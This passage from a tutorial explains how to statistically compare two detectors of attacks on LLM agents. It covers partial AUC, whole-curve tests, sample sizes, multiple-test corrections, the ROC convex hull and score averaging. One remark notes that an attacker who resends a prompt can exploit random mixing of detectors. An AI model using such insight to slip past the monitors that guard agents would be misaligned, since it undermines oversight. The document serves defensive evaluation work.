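To compare detectors over a range of FPRs, the evaluator can run the same paired bootstrap on the partial AUC instead of the TPR. Robin and colleagues did this for the neurological score and the blood marker in their study of brain haemorrhage. The two partial areas did not differ significantly up to 10% FPR (p = 0.8). They differed significantly at TPRs above 90% (p = 0.005), but the researchers disregarded that difference because they wanted a test with few false alarms.

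*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* suggests a way to gain statistical power. Under its model of well-behaved curves, the detector with the larger AUC also has the larger partial AUC. The evaluator therefore first tests whether the curves fit that model and, if the test finds no departure, compares the whole AUCs with DeLong's method. This is risky for safety detectors. A and B don't fit the model, but a small test set might not reveal that, and the evaluator would then compare them by AUC, which ranks them in the wrong order at the working threshold.

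Two detectors can also have the same AUC and very different curves. If A's positives scored lower, so that its AUC fell to B's 0.915, A would catch 15% of attacks at 1% FPR, while B would still catch 58%. At 30% FPR, A would catch 95% and B 90%. DeLong's test compares AUCs, so it would show no difference between these detectors no matter how large the test set was.

*A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves* (Venkatraman and Begg, 1996) presents a test of whether two curves are the same at every operating point. The test statistic adds up the absolute gaps between the curves, so one detector's lead at one end can't cancel the other's lead at the other end. To estimate how large this total would be by chance, the procedure converts each detector's scores to ranks, then many times over swaps the two detectors' ranks on randomly chosen examples, ranks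 the results again and recalculates the total. If few of the shuffled totals are as large as the real one, the curves probably differ. In the paper's simulations, the test was about as powerful as a comparison of AUCs when the curves were parallel, and much more powerful when they crossed.

A significant result on the whole-curve test means only that the curves differ somewhere. In the haemorrhage study the test gave a p-value of 0.004, although the two predictors performed almost equally in the range that mattered. The test is therefore useful as a warning that an AUC comparison may be missing a difference between the curves, but it can't be used to choose a detector for a particular budget.

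### A procedure for choosing

For an operator with one main false-positive budget, these methods fit together as follows:

1. Before scoring the test set, write down the budget, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter. The smallest difference might be five points of TPR if switching detectors takes a month of engineering.
2. Score the same examples with both detectors, keeping a record of which examples belong to the same cluster.
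3. Plot both ROC curves with confidence bands, on a logarithmic FPR axis. The plot shows whether the curves cross near the budget and how quickly the bands widen below it. Overlapping bands are no better as a test than overlapping intervals.
4. Calculate the paired interval for the difference in TPR at the budget.
5. If that interval settles the question, choose by it, even if AUC points the other way. If it doesn't, report that the comparison is undecided and how many more examples would be needed.

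With five points as the smallest difference that matters, the interval for B's TPR minus A's could lead to several conclusions:

| 95% interval, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 8 to 46 | B is better by enough to matter |
| 1 to 12 | B is better, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| −3 to 4 | Any difference is too small to matter, so choose on cost or speed |
| −6 to 60 | Undecided |

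The last two rows would both count as "not significant", although only one rules out an important difference between the detectors. Fixing the smallest important difference in advance makes it possible to tell them apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets equivalence bounds before testing for the same purpose.

The number of negatives needed follows from the variance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, ignoring pairing,

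negatives needed = (s₁² + s₂²) × b(1 − b) ÷ [(δ ÷ 2.8)² − (V₁ + V₂) ÷ m]

For A and B with 100 positives, this comes to about 1,000 negatives. Showing that B's lead exceeds five points takes about 3,100 negatives, because δ is then 0.22 instead of 0.27. If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of negatives is enough. For detectors that catch 50% and 60%, the evaluator would need more than about 385 positives even with perfectly known thresholds. Pairing reduces all these numbers, but the evaluator can't tell by how much until both detectors have scored some of the same examples.

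An operator may still have to pick a detector when the evidence doesn't show which one is better. It is then reasonable to pick the one with the higher measured TPR at the false-positive budget, as long as nobody later cites the choice as evidence that the detector is better.

### Several budgets or several detectors

Comparing every pair of five detectors at three budgets takes 30 tests. Even if all five were equally good, we would still expect one or two of the 30 to be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* uses, divides the 5% by the number of tests. B's lead over A at 1% FPR, with 1,000 negatives, has a p-value of about 0.0053. It would remain significant as one of nine tests (0.05 ÷ 9 = 0.0056) but not as one of ten (0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005).

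Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* applies it across the five parts of its experiment. Both corrections are stricter than necessary for neighbouring budgets, because a detector that leads at 1% FPR will usually lead at 0.8% too.

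Running fewer tests is often better. An evaluator can choose one main budget for testing and only describe the results at the others, or compare each new detector only with the one already in use. With five detectors in total, the second approach takes four tests instead of ten. A single test of whether all the AUCs are equal is less helpful. Yue calls such tests uninformative because a significant result doesn't show which detectors differ.

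### Using both detectors

Provost and Fawcett proposed plotting the ROC curves of all available detectors together and drawing the tightest boundary over the top that never bends inward, which they called the ROC convex hull. A detector whose curve never touches the hull isn't the best choice for any combination of base rate and error costs, so the operator can discard it.

For A and B, the hull follows B's curve up to an FPR of about 3.6%, where B catches 70%. It then runs straight to A's point at 8.2% FPR and 82% TPR, and follows A's curve from there. An operator can reach any point on the straight part by setting the detectors at its two endpoints and sending each request to one of them at random. At a 6% FPR budget, either detector alone catches about 75%, while sending roughly half the requests to each would catch 76%. This small gain has a drawback, because an attacker who can resend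 the same prompt gets another chance of drawing the detector that misses it. At 1% FPR, the hull is the same as B's curve, so mixing the detectors gives no gain.

Averaging the scores can improve detection much more, or can make it worse. The scores first need a common scale, for example one on which each detector's scores for harmless examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If A's and B's scores were independent among attacks and among harmless examples, the average would catch 78% of attacks at 1% FPR, compared with 58% for B alone. With a correlation of 0.8 in both groups, it would catch only about 55%. Two detectors that make the same mistakes are therefore easy to compare precisely, but combining them helps little. This may be part of why Chegini and colleagues got mixed results on safety when they averaged the scores with and without reasoning.

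A hull or a weighted average tends to look better on the data used to build it than it really is, as does any version chosen on the test set. An evaluator who combines detectors should therefore set the weights and thresholds on one set of examples and compare the combination with the best single detector on another set.
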